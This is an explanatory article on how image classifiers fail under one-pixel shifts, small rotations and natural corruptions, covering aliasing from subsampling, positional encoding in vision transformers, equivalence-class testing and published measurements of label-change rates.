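# How image classifiers fail under small shifts, rotations and natural corruptions

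## What an image classifier should ignore, and why testers rely on it

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "pedestrian" or "golf ball". Photo libraries use classifiers to sort pictures, and driver-assistance systems use close relatives of them to find people and vehicles on the road. Nearly all of today's classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with constants learned from labelled examples. They are very accurate on ordinary test pictures, but unexpectedly brittle. Azulay and Weiss (2018) found in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that moving a photograph by one pixel, a change no person notices, can change the label. Rotations of a few degrees can do the same, and so can fog, blur or sensor noise.

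Nobody can test an image classifier on every picture, so testers try some and let each one stand for many similar pictures. This assumes that the classifier will handle the similar pictures the same way. Studies of small shifts, rotations and corruptions test that assumption directly.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier is a function f from pixel values to labels. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers. Each number can take 256 values, so the number of possible inputs has more than 362,000 digits. In ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that most of the research uses, the output is one of 1,000 labels.

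Convolutional networks, for years the standard design, process an image in layers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, say 3 by 3, over the image, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image contains the pattern that the weights match, such as an edge. Pooling condenses small neighbourhoods of a feature map, often by keeping only the largest value in each, so the row 3, 1, 0, 2 pooled in pairs becomes 3, 2. Striding, or subsampling, keeps only every n-th position, so a stride of 2 in both directions leaves a quarter of the values. Many networks end with global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average and so discards the remaining information about position.

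A vision transformer instead starts by cutting the image into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224-by-224-pixel image becomes a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers, and later layers combine the lists, weighting each patch's contribution by its relation to the others. The grid stays fixed when the picture moves, so a sideways shift of one pixel moves a column of pixels across every vertical patch border.

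There were good reasons to expect convolutional networks to ignore position. They apply the same weights across the whole image, so if a pedestrian moves ten pixels to the right, the response to her should move by the same amount. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, calls a representation shift-equivariant if it moves in step with the input, and shift-invariant if it stays identical when the input moves. Equivariant layers followed by a global average should therefore give an invariant output. Azulay and Weiss show that, edge effects aside, this is true of a network in which every stride is one. Practical networks use larger strides, and the guarantee fails because of aliasing, the distortion that comes from sampling a signal too coarsely.

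The expectation goes back at least to the 1980s, when Kunihiko Fukushima claimed that shifting a pattern did not affect the final response of his "neocognitron", a forerunner of the convolutional network, at all. Training practice also supports the expectation, because developers usually train a network on crops of random size and position (data augmentation), so its training data includes the same photograph at many offsets.

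### The slight variants of one picture

A transformation is label-preserving if the correct label is the same before and after it. People judge this by looking at the images. Azulay and Weiss report that a human could not see the difference between two images that differed by their one-pixel changes, and could recognise the objects equally well in both. Larger changes can alter the correct label. A "6" rotated by ten degrees is still a 6, but rotating it by 180 degrees makes it a 9. Fog preserves the label "pedestrian" until it is too dense for a person to see the pedestrian.

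For shifts and rotations the set of variants has an exact description. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotate an image about its centre by an angle θ and then shift it by δu and δv pixels, so that the pixel at (u, v) moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu  
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

Suppose a tester allows shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction and rotations of up to 10 degrees either way. Whole-pixel shifts give 7 × 7 = 49 positions and whole-degree rotations give 21 angles, which together make 1,029 versions of one photograph. These are only a sample of the allowed versions, because the angle can also fall between whole degrees.

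Such variants look alike to a person, but their pixel values can differ greatly. Rotating a 224-by-224-pixel image by 10 degrees moves its corners by about 28 pixels. Much of the research on fooling classifiers had defined "similar" as a small total change in pixel values, and Engstrom and colleagues point out that this definition leaves out small rotations and shifts. They add that a rigorous definition of visual similarity would have to capture human perception, which nobody knows how to do. A limited range of shifts and angles is a workable substitute.

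What is in the set also depends on implementation details. Rotated pixels rarely land exactly on the grid, so software has to interpolate, and it also has to fill the empty corners. A shift needs new pixels at the edge. A cyclic shift takes them from the opposite edge, which is convenient for theory but never happens in a camera. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, prefer crop shifts, in which a 224-pixel window moves over a larger image and brings a new strip of the scene into view, as if the camera had turned slightly. They use only images in which the labelled object stays fully visible in every crop, so the shifts preserve the label.

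### How one test comes to stand for many

A program that computes ticket prices from a passenger's age might let children under 6 travel free and charge half fare for ages 6 to 15, full fare for 16 to 64, and a reduced fare for 65 and over. A tester tries one age from each group, such as 3, 10, 40 and 70, rather than all hundred or so. She reasons that ages 23 and 40 run the same lines of code, so a defect in the full fare would show up at either.

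This is equivalence-class testing, also known as equivalence partitioning. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies testers, teaches it at entry level. According to ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the tester divides the data into groups whose members she expects the program to process in the same way, and one test per group is sufficient. Testers usually combine this with boundary value analysis. If a programmer wrote "over 65" where the rule means "65 or over", the program handles ages 40 and 70 correctly and gets only 65 wrong, so the tester also tests the ages on either side of each limit. ISTQB restricts boundary value analysis to ordered groups, in which everything between two members is also a member.

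De Luca, De Angelis and colleagues (2026) write in *Inferring Equivalence Classes from Legacy Undocumented Embedded Binaries for ISO 26262-Compliant Testing* that ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, mandates systematic techniques such as this one for software with high safety ratings (they use the weaker word "recommend" in the preceding sentence). Their work shows why the technique suits conventional code so well. They take compiled firmware whose documentation is missing and recover the classes from the program itself, by tracing which input conditions lead to which output. One small function has three classes: inputs above 1,344, inputs from 540 to 688, and everything else.

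Nobody can read a list like that off an image classifier, because no line of its code compares anything with "pedestrian" and every picture goes through the same sequence of layers. Testers rely instead on an analogous claim that if the classifier recognises the pedestrian in one version of a picture, it recognises her in all the slight variants. The claim is plausible because it is true of people. The equivalent claim about the ticket program follows from its code, but for the classifier it is a hypothesis about what training has produced.

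Engineers have looked for other ways to define the classes. *DeepTest* (2017), a method for testing driving networks, defines them by neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that an input activates. It assumes that the network behaves similarly for inputs with similar coverage. That is a large assumption, since two pictures can activate equal shares of quite different units. *TopoMap* (2025), which presents a method for mapping test inputs by their features, reviews earlier work and finds no direct application of the established partition techniques to deep-learning software.

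### Uniform regions, at two levels

Hamlet and Taylor (1990) mostly criticize partition testing in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, but they state that one test per class is enough when the program either succeeds on every member of the class or fails on every member. They call such a class homogeneous. Here it is called a uniform region, a set of inputs on which the system is right everywhere or wrong everywhere. Uniformity concerns correctness, so a region where the classifier labels a pedestrian "post" on some inputs and "cyclist" on others is still uniform. The classifier is wrong throughout the region, and any single test would reveal this.

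For images, the term applies at two levels. The smaller region consists of the variants of one photograph, such as the 1,029 versions above. The larger is a class that an engineer might write into a requirement, such as "pedestrian in light rain", which includes pictures of different people, coats and streets, and every slight variant of each picture.

Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, formalise the larger kind. They treat the network as a function on all possible pixel values, add a separate function that checks each output against the truth, and sort inputs by categories such as day or night. A class shows "believed equivalence" if all the test cases in it so far have received the same verdict, but a new case can contradict that belief. In their example, experts expect the system to detect a vehicle in front when the weather is sunny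 and the road is straight, but it may miss a white vehicle on a road covered with snow.

If the classifier is right on everything in the class "pedestrian in light rain", it is right on all variants of each picture in that class. But it could give the same result on every variant of each picture and still be wrong on part of the class, for example by recognising one pedestrian at every offset and missing another at every offset. The class is also harder to check. A tester can list shifts and angles, but she cannot list all the pictures of pedestrians in light rain, and she would first have to decide how light the rain must be.

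### Three measures, worked on four pictures

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, t is a transformation from the allowed set, and 1{...} equals 1 when the statement in braces holds and 0 otherwise.

Consistency is the probability that a randomly chosen transformation leaves the prediction unchanged:

consistency = average over x and t of 1{f(t(x)) = f(x)}

Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right under every transformation tested:

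worst-case accuracy = average over x of the minimum over t of 1{f(t(x)) = y}

Failure probability is the chance of a wrong output when t comes from a stated distribution D:

failure probability = P(f(t(x)) ≠ y), with t drawn from D

It can describe one image or, averaged, a whole set.

Here is an invented example with four pictures, all of which show a pedestrian, under five horizontal shifts.

| Picture | Unshifted | 2 left | 1 left | 1 right | 2 right | 3 right |
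|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian |
| B | pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian | cyclist | pedestrian | pedestrian |
| C | post | post | post | post | post | post |
| D | post | pedestrian | post | post | post | pedestrian |

The shifted predictions match the unshifted one 5 times for A, 4 for B, 5 for C and 3 for D, so consistency is 17 of 20, or 85%. Only A is right under all five shifts, so worst-case accuracy is 1 in 4, or 25%. A, B, C and D have 0, 1, 5 and 3 wrong predictions, so if all five shifts are equally likely, the average failure probability is 9 in 20, or 45%.

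The last figure depends on the shift distribution D. Suppose the camera mostly jitters by a single pixel, so that "1 left" and "1 right" each have probability 35% and the other three shifts 10% each. The failure probability then rises from 20% to 35% for image B and from 60% to 80% for image D, and the average rises to about 54%. Worst-case accuracy stays at 25% however the shifts are weighted, as long as all of them remain in the set.

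If a tester tries only the unshifted pictures, her results for A and C hold for all their variants, because the classifier gives the same result across each set. For B they don't, because the classifier is right on the unshifted picture and wrong when it moves one pixel to the right. Adding the extreme shifts, as in boundary analysis, would not catch this, because the classifier is right on B at both ends of the range and wrong at some shifts in between.

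Consistency and accuracy need to be kept separate because a classifier can be perfectly consistent and always wrong, as it is on picture C. Published measures differ on this point, and their names do not always make the difference clear. Shifman and Weiss define "adversarial robustness" as the share of images whose prediction no allowed shift changes, whether or not it is correct. In the example, A and C both count, which gives 50%, while worst-case accuracy is 25%. Azulay and Weiss use "failure probability" for the chance that the prediction changes. Zhang measures consistency between two randomly shifted copies rather than between a shifted copy and the original, which gives 80% instead of 85% on the four pictures.

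Stable errors like C's are common in real networks. Shifman and Weiss report that ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, classified 76.74% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Its consistency under one-pixel crop shifts was 94.50%, and no one-pixel shift could change its label for 86.45% of images. If the percentages describe the same photographs, the network gave at least 9.7% of them a wrong label that it kept under every one-pixel shift.

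## Why subsampling makes the output depend on position

Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, designed a network to tolerate shifts in a pattern by alternating two kinds of layer. Cells in the first kind respond to small features, and copies of each cell cover every position, as in a convolution. Each cell in the second kind responds if at least one feature cell in a small area does, so a feature can move a little within that area without changing the response. Three such pairs of layers increase the tolerance step by step, until one cell covers the whole image.

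The layers also shrink, which turned out to be the design's weak point. The input had 16 by 16 positions, and the three tolerant layers had 10 by 10, then 6 by 6, then a single position per feature. Fukushima trained the network on the digits 0 to 4, showing each one 20 times, and based his claim on how it responded afterwards. The network could also learn all ten digits, but small changes to its parameters then affected the result critically. A few digits on a small grid are thin evidence for a general property.

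### A warning from signal processing

Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues (1992), in *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms*, studied wavelet transforms, which split a signal into bands of coarser and finer detail by convolving it with small filters and keeping only some of the results (subsampling). They took an input whose transform has a single nonzero value and shifted it by one sample, which spread the signal's energy within and across the bands. They wrote that "we cannot literally expect translation invariance in a system based on convolution and subsampling" unless the shift is a multiple of every subsampling factor in the system.

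By the sampling theorem, samples capture a signal completely only if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. If a row of pixels alternates 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, keeping every second pixel gives either 1, 1, 1 or 0, 0, 0, depending on the starting pixel. The stripes become a uniform area, and a one-pixel shift turns it from white to black. A stride of 2 in a convolutional network does the same to a feature map with equally fine detail. The output can represent only patterns that take at least four input positions to repeat, and finer patterns appear as false coarse ones.

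### Shiftable responses

Simoncelli and colleagues also defined a weaker property, shiftability, that a system with subsampling can have, and Azulay and Weiss apply it to networks. Let r(x) be the response of a feature detector at position x. They call r convolutional if it is shift-equivariant, as it is for any stack of convolutions and pointwise operations without subsampling. The sum of r over all positions then stays the same when the image moves, because it adds the same numbers in different places. Global average pooling is this sum divided by a constant.

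With a subsampling factor s, the network keeps r only at grid positions xᵢ that lie s apart. The response is shiftable if these samples determine r everywhere, through a fixed interpolation function B:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

By the sampling theorem, this is possible if the grid is fine enough for the highest frequency in r, and only then. To prove that pooling is now invariant, Azulay and Weiss sum both sides over all positions x and swap the order of the sums:

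Σₓ r(x) = Σₓ Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

K is the sum of B over all positions, which is the same for every grid point because shifting B doesn't change its total. The left-hand side doesn't change when the image moves, and K is constant, so the sum over the samples doesn't change either. The individual samples still change with every shift, but a classifier that uses only their sum gives the same answer.

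Whether coarser sampling preserves a real detector's response depends on how sharp that response is. A detector that fires only when a dog's eye is exactly at the centre of its field produces an isolated peak, which contains many high frequencies. If a detector also responds weakly when the eye is slightly off centre, it produces a smooth hump, which can be sampled more coarsely. Azulay and Weiss moved an object in an image and compared the feature maps of three networks. In the oldest, VGG16, the final response was blurred and its total seemed to stay constant. The two newer networks had sharper responses, which disappeared from their last layers at one of the offsets.

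### A spike, a blur and a ReLU

Suppose a detector outputs 1 at position 4 of a row and 0 everywhere else, and the network keeps only the even positions. The kept values sum to 1. If the image moves by one pixel, the 1 lands on position 5 and the network discards it. The kept values then sum to 0, and the later layers receive no signal from the feature.

Engineers normally prevent this by blurring before they sample. Weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 spread the spike over three positions, and the even positions then sum to 0.5 wherever the spike falls. But networks also contain nonlinear steps, most commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, usually after the network has added a learned constant called the bias. With a bias of −0.3, the sums differ again, at 0.2 for a spike in an even position and 0 for a spike in an odd one.

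| Step | Spike at 4: values at 2, 4, 6 | Sum | Spike at 5: values at 2, 4, 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep even positions | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Blur, then keep even positions | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Then subtract 0.3 and apply the ReLU | 0, 0.2, 0 | 0.2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

This happens because the ReLU undoes the blur. At full resolution, the blurred spike is 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. Subtracting 0.3 and applying the ReLU leaves 0, 0.2, 0, which is a spike again.

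The high frequencies that a ReLU or other nonlinearity creates cause aliasing even if the subsampling comes first. This follows from Azulay and Weiss's proof that subsampling first and running the later layers on the small map gives the same numbers as running those layers at full resolution, with their filters spread out to match, and subsampling at the end. In a purely linear system, one sufficiently strong blur at the start would protect every later layer from aliasing, because linear operations can't bring back frequencies that the blur has removed.

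Equal sums are also a weaker property than shiftability. To rebuild the blurred spike at position 4 from its one nonzero sample, B would have to be 0.5, 1, 0.5. Applying the same B to the samples of the blurred spike at position 5 gives 0.25 at that position, where the true value is 0.5. The sums agree only because this blur completely flattens the alternating pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, the one pattern that sampling with a stride of 2 can make indistinguishable from a constant.

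A better blur doesn't solve the problem. Azulay and Weiss use the longer filter 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Their two sums are both 8 before a threshold of 5 is applied, and 0 and 6 after it. They construct a similar failure with an ideal filter, which removes every frequency above the limit. With a bias of 0 in the example above, the ReLU would change nothing and the sums would stay equal, so whether a trained network is shiftable depends on what it has learned, not only on its architecture.

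### One translation in 3,600

Subsampling factors multiply, so five layers with a stride of 2 give a total factor of 32. Azulay and Weiss put the total for InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks they tested, at 60. Its response is guaranteed to be invariant only when the image moves by a multiple of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is true of 1 in 3,600 (60 × 60) translations. Azulay and Weiss cite experiments by Zhang in which invariance held at exact multiples of the subsampling factor.

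None of these translations is small. InceptionResNetV2 takes images 299 pixels wide, so a 60-pixel shift is about a fifth of the image's width. Of the 49 whole-pixel shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, the guarantee covers only the one that doesn't move the image.

The other 48 don't necessarily change the label, because the pooled totals can move a little without changing which of the 1,000 classes scores highest. ResNet-50 subsamples heavily and still kept its label under most one-pixel crop shifts. The figure of 1 in 3,600 is how often the architecture guarantees the result. How often the label changes depends on the learned weights and on how clearly the top class leads, so it has to be measured.

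According to the theory, each stride and nonlinearity makes the output more sensitive to shifts, so sensitivity should grow with depth. Azulay and Weiss attached a new classifier to the output of various intermediate layers in trained networks and shifted the input by one pixel. With early layers, the prediction changed less than 5% of the time, and this share grew with depth.

The response depends on where a feature falls relative to the sampling grid as well as how far it has moved, so there is also no reason to expect all shifts below some size to be safe.

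### Image borders

Even without subsampling, the edges of the image can make a network's output depend on position. A filter centred on the first pixel of a row needs a value from outside the image, and networks commonly supply a zero (zero padding). If the spike sits at position 0, a quarter of the blurred spike falls outside the image, and the total is 0.75 instead of 1. In a deep network this effect spreads inwards, since each layer's filters carry it a little further from the edge.

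Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, make the convolution cyclic by replacing the zeros with values from the opposite edge. The lost quarter re-enters on the other side, and the total is 1 again. In one of their small transformers, this change left ImageNet accuracy at 70.4%, so it seems to do little harm to accuracy.

But this restores invariance only for cyclic shifts. The two pictures in a crop shift differ at the edges, so they are not exact shifted copies of each other, and a theorem about shifted copies cannot guarantee equal outputs. Michaeli and Soudry limit their guarantee to cyclic shifts, including shifts by a fraction of a pixel if an idealised interpolation produces them.

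### Patches, positions and attention

Vision transformers subsample in their first step. Michaeli and Soudry point out that cutting an image into patches and applying the same linear map to each one is a convolution whose stride equals the patch width. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, only shifts by multiples of 16 in both directions move whole patches onto other patches, and these make up 1 in 256 shifts. Blurring is a poor solution here because a blur strong enough for a stride of 16 would remove most of the fine detail.

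Absolute positional encoding breaks equivariance even for the 1 in 256 shifts that move the image by whole patches. The attention layers, which combine information across patches, would otherwise ignore the patches' order, so designers add to each patch's list of numbers a vector that identifies its place in the grid. When a patch moves one place to the right, it receives a different vector, and the later layers get different numbers for identical content. *REViT* (2026), which presents a transformer designed for rotated and mirrored images, describes relative encoding as an alternative. Relative encoding represents only the offset between two patches and therefore preserves equivariance, but the network has to recompute it in every attention step of every layer. Michaeli and Soudry caution that it helps only with shifts by whole patches, because smaller shifts still change the patch contents.

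Softmax attention is also sensitive to shifts smaller than a patch. To weight the patches' contributions, the softmax takes the exponential of each similarity score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. A shift by whole patches only reorders the scores, but a smaller shift changes them. Suppose the scores behave like the blurred spike, so that they are 0, 0.5, 0 before the shift and 0, 0.25, 0.25 after it. The scores have the same sum, but their exponentials sum to about 3.65 before and 3.57 after, so the weights change. Michaeli and Soudry prove that the output of certain kinds of attention without this softmax shifts with the input, even for fractional shifts. These versions first sum products of features over all positions, and because that total doesn't depend on the image's position, applying a nonlinear function to it doesn't break the property. They state without proof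 that ordinary softmax attention lacks this property, which is consistent with the example above.

The amount of position information in a transformer's features seems to depend on training as well as on the position encoding. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) tried to predict each patch's coordinates from its features with a linear formula, using 100 microscope images of materials because such images have no preferred direction. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for guessing the average. The small version of DINOv2, a network trained without labels, scored 0.86, and its successor DINOv3 scored 0.97. Transformers trained with labels or captions scored far lower, with 0.07 for a standard vision transformer, 0.12 for CLIP and 0.21 for DeiT.

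The choice of encoding can't be the whole explanation, because DINOv3 uses a relative encoding and the three low-scoring models use an absolute one. Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a single attention layer as a toy model, and it learned to output coordinates with DINOv3's type of encoding too. Their probe measures features, not whether the predicted label changes. A low score doesn't make a classifier shift-invariant, because the model still divides the image into a grid of patches.

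Removing the positional encoding from a trained network doesn't fix the problem. *SEIS* (2026), which introduces a score for equivariance, reports that deleting, shuffling or randomising the encoding in a trained transformer lowered its score from 0.56 to between 0.45 and 0.47. But the transformer had learned to use the encoding and wasn't retrained after the change, so we can't infer much from this about networks trained without one. When Michaeli and Soudry trained one of their small models without the encoding, its accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 70.7%, though that model also contains convolutions, which may supply the missing positional information. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) gradually removes the encoding during training, so the finished network has none.

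### Why augmented training falls short

Training is not enough to remove the dependence on position, as Azulay and Weiss explain. A network could in principle learn smooth filters, which would make its responses shiftable, and random cropping encourages this. But training reduces errors on the training photographs at their various offsets, and does not reward invariance for other pictures. Azulay and Weiss distinguish full invariance, which holds for any pattern, from partial invariance, which holds only for patterns that resemble the training set.

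The difference matters because ImageNet photographs have similar compositions, with the subject centred and filling the frame. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that almost all the pictures were centred close-ups of the face. They also examined the other categories, and call the dataset "extremely biased" in the position and size of objects. A network can therefore classify every training picture correctly while being invariant only within that narrow range of positions and sizes.

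If this explanation is correct, small changes should alter predictions more often for unusual pictures than for typical ones. Azulay and Weiss first shrank test photographs and placed them on a larger background. When the pasted photograph was about 220 pixels across, close to the size the networks expected, a one-pixel change altered the prediction about 10% of the time. At 100 pixels, it altered the newer networks' predictions about 30% of the time. This increase fits the explanation, but it could also occur because a one-pixel change is larger relative to a smaller object.

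Their other test avoids that difficulty by using ordinary crops, like those in training. For each of 1,000 test photographs, they found the ten most similar training photographs, judged by the features in a late layer of ResNet-50, and used the similarity to measure how typical the picture was. The chance that a one-pixel shift changed the label was close to zero for the most typical pictures and approached 30% for the least typical. All three networks showed the same pattern. Unusual pictures may be harder to classify, so that the top two classes are nearly tied and a small change can swap them. Azulay and Weiss checked a related possibility by testing whether one network's confidence predicted another network's stability. It did, but the effect seemed weaker than that of similarity to the training set, so difficulty probably explains only part of the pattern.

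They also varied the augmentation on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images. They trained one copy of ResNet-50 without augmentation, one on images shrunk and moved around on a black background, and one on images enlarged and cropped. Each kind of augmentation improved stability mainly for test images altered in the same way. They saw no sign that a network had learned translation invariance in general.

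*Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021) shows that part of the obstacle is structural. A filter can only blur if it covers at least two positions. Networks of the ResNet family contain shortcuts that carry a feature map past several layers, and some of these shortcuts shrink the map using a filter that covers a single position, with a stride of 2. Because this filter can't mix a value with its neighbours, it drops three quarters of the positions without smoothing, whatever the training data. The only protection would be for earlier layers to smooth the map first.

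### Rotations, weather and noise

According to the theory, a network that never subsamples should be invariant to translations of any image, including kinds of images it never trained on. Azulay and Weiss built such a network for CIFAR-10 and found that it had this invariance, with about the same accuracy as its subsampling counterpart, but the method requires too much computation for larger images.

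Rotating a picture changes the values in a feature map as well as their positions, because a filter that matches vertical edges responds less to tilted ones. A network can therefore change its answer under rotation even if it has no subsampling. Simoncelli and colleagues treat orientation as a separate kind of shiftability, which requires filters at enough angles to calculate the response at every angle in between. Two are enough for a simple edge filter, because the response at angle θ is cos θ times the response of the upright filter plus sin θ times that of the same filter turned by 90 degrees. Ordinary training doesn't force a network to learn such sets of filters. According to *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026), exact rotation equivariance is hard to enforce in transformers because the positional encoding breaks the symmetry.

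Aliasing can still contribute to failures under rotation. Azulay and Weiss extend their proof to changes in which different parts of an image move by different amounts, provided each detector's receptive field stays inside one part. A rotation of a few degrees comes close to this because it shifts each small region and turns it only slightly. Detectors that are not shiftable will respond more or less strongly in each region, as they do when the whole image shifts.

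Fog, blur and sensor noise change pixel values without moving anything, so the proof doesn't apply to them. A perfectly shift-invariant classifier could still miss a pedestrian in fog at every offset. But corruptions and aliasing are partly related, because noise adds fine detail, and subsampling without a blur folds that detail into the coarse patterns that later layers use. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that adding blur filters at the vulnerable points also improved accuracy on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of artificially corrupted photographs.

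## How often a one-pixel shift or other fixed small change alters the output

Aliasing explains why a small shift can change a label, but not how often it does. The simplest way to measure how often is to choose one small change in advance, apply it to many images and count the outputs that differ. Because the experimenter doesn't search for the most damaging change, the result describes ordinary small changes rather than the worst case.

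### Six networks and four kinds of one-pixel change

Azulay and Weiss tested six pretrained networks from two public software libraries: VGG16, ResNet-50 and InceptionResNetV2 from Keras, and VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet121 from PyTorch. They ran each network on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, in pairs of images that differed by one pixel. They made the pairs in four ways:

- Crop: cut a random square out of the photograph and resize it to 224 by 224 pixels, then repeat with the square moved diagonally by one pixel.
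- Black frame: shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, place it somewhere on a black 224-by-224-pixel background, then move it by one pixel.
- Filled frame: do the same, but fill the background with averaged colours from the photograph.
- Rescaling: leave the shrunken photograph where it is and enlarge it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

In the crop test, the top prediction changed for about 5 to 14% of images. When the photograph was shrunk and placed in a larger frame, the rate reached almost 30%. The table gives the share of changed predictions for five of the networks.

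| Network | Library | Crop | Black frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Keras | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16 | PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet-50 | Keras | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet-50 | PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet121 | PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |

In the crop test, the Keras copy of ResNet-50 changed its prediction more than twice as often as the other copy, although the two are nominally the same design. A tester therefore can't assume that the rate for one trained network applies to another of the same name.

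A tiny change can flip a label if two classes are nearly tied, so Azulay and Weiss also measured how much the probability of the network's top-ranked class changed. For the Keras copy of ResNet-50, it changed by an average of 5.8 percentage points in the crop test and 9.3 in the black-frame test. A one-pixel shift can therefore change the scores substantially, which makes it unlikely that near-ties explain most of the flips. The averages include images whose label stayed the same, so they don't measure the change in a typical flip.

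The rates below 5% that Azulay and Weiss found for early layers also come from the crop test. Early layers are still no better basis for a classifier, because they respond to simple patterns such as edges, which don't distinguish 1,000 classes well.

### Is a shrunken photograph a fair test?

The highest rates come from photographs shrunk and placed in a frame, and the networks were not trained on such images. Azulay and Weiss raise this objection and reply that a fully invariant network would handle unusual images too, so the test does show that these networks lack full invariance. It doesn't show whether they are invariant for images like those in training. The crop test addresses that question because it cuts its squares by a standard training procedure, and the labels still changed for 5 to 14% of images.

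The crop test doesn't give the network quite the same information twice, because a random crop can remove part of the object and the two images in a pair differ slightly at the edges. A framed photograph has the same content in both positions, but its border is unusual (though some ImageNet pictures have black borders).

Which rate is more relevant depends on the pictures a system will receive. A program that sorts holiday photographs mostly gets large, centred subjects, as in ImageNet, so the crop rate is more relevant. A distant pedestrian in a dashboard camera's image is small, like the framed photographs, but is surrounded by a street instead of a black border. The crop rate probably understates how often the output would change for that pedestrian, and the black-frame rate was measured with a border that the camera's images won't have.

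### Models trained on web images

These six networks are old and learned from only about 1.3 million photographs. Later web-scale models learned from hundreds of millions or billions of internet images, and some researchers expected so much varied data to make them robust without any change in design.

Shifman and Weiss tested OpenCLIP, which was trained on two billion captioned images, and DINOv2. They shifted the crop of 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel and checked whether each of two outputs changed. The first was the label. The second was the nearest image, meaning whichever of 1,300 pictures of the same class had the representation most similar to the photograph's. A representation here is the list of several hundred to about 2,000 numbers that the network produces for an image.

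The studies either picked a one-pixel shift at random or searched all one-pixel shifts for one that changed the output. The table converts their results into the share of images whose output changed.

| Model | Label, random shift | Label, adversary | Nearest image, random shift | Nearest image, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 24.0% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 13.7% | 34.4% |
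| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 18.0% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

ResNet-50's label changes after 5.5% of random shifts, close to the 6.1% that Azulay and Weiss found for the PyTorch version, although the two teams prepared their crops differently. DINOv2 is clearly more stable than ResNet-50, but ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional network trained only on ImageNet, is slightly more stable than DINOv2 in all four columns. Web-scale data therefore can't explain ConvNeXt-L's stability, and it didn't make DINOv2 more stable than ConvNeXt-L.

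OpenCLIP's labels are about as unstable as ResNet-50's, but the comparison is uneven. Shifman and Weiss assigned OpenCLIP's labels by looking up the most similar labelled images, but used a trained linear classifier for the other three models in the table. OpenCLIP was also less accurate here, at 69% against 77% for ResNet-50, and Shifman and Weiss note that label stability tends to rise with accuracy.

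### Why the same shift gives 2% or 38%

For DINOv2, a one-pixel shift changes the output for 2% of images or for 38%, depending on the measure. Most of the gap comes from whether the output is the label or the nearest picture. Suppose a picture of a golf ball lies at a distance of 0.500 from picture A and 0.502 from picture B, which also show golf balls, and 0.800 from the nearest picture of anything else. A shift that alters these distances by 0.003 can make B the nearest picture instead of A, but changing the label would require altering them by about 0.3. Near-ties like the one between A and B are likely among 1,300 pictures of the same class.

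Shifman and Weiss describe their nearest-image result as a "significant change" in the representation for about 40% of images. This overstates what they measured, because even a small change can reorder two close candidates. In one of their own examples, DINOv2 matched the 1,024 possible crops of a photograph of a baby with a lens cap to four different pictures, but those pictures still resembled the original.

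In another example, however, DINOv2's probability for "golf ball" rose and fell sharply as the crop moved sideways a few pixels at a time. In similar pictures, the probability rose and fell at regular intervals, which Shifman and Weiss attribute to the fixed grid of patches.

The rest of the gap arises because the adversary can choose among eight one-pixel shifts (up, down, left, right and the four diagonals). If the random shifts come evenly from the same eight, the two label-change rates for DINOv2 imply that a vulnerable picture's label changes under about three of them. A tester who tried one random shift on such a picture would miss the problem about 63% of the time.

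The nearest-image rate matters most for visual search and finding duplicates, where the user sees which picture comes first. For a system that only outputs a label such as "pedestrian", the relevant measure is the label rate. The label rate still includes some harmless changes, because ImageNet has separate classes for many dog breeds, and switching between two terriers counts as much as switching from a dog to a bicycle.

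The random-shift rate estimates how often the output will change in use if small shifts occur at random. The adversary's rate is stricter: it measures how often at least one of the shifts changes the output, and so how often a test on one photograph fails to hold for all its shifted copies. DINOv2 kept its label under all eight one-pixel shifts for 93% of the photographs.

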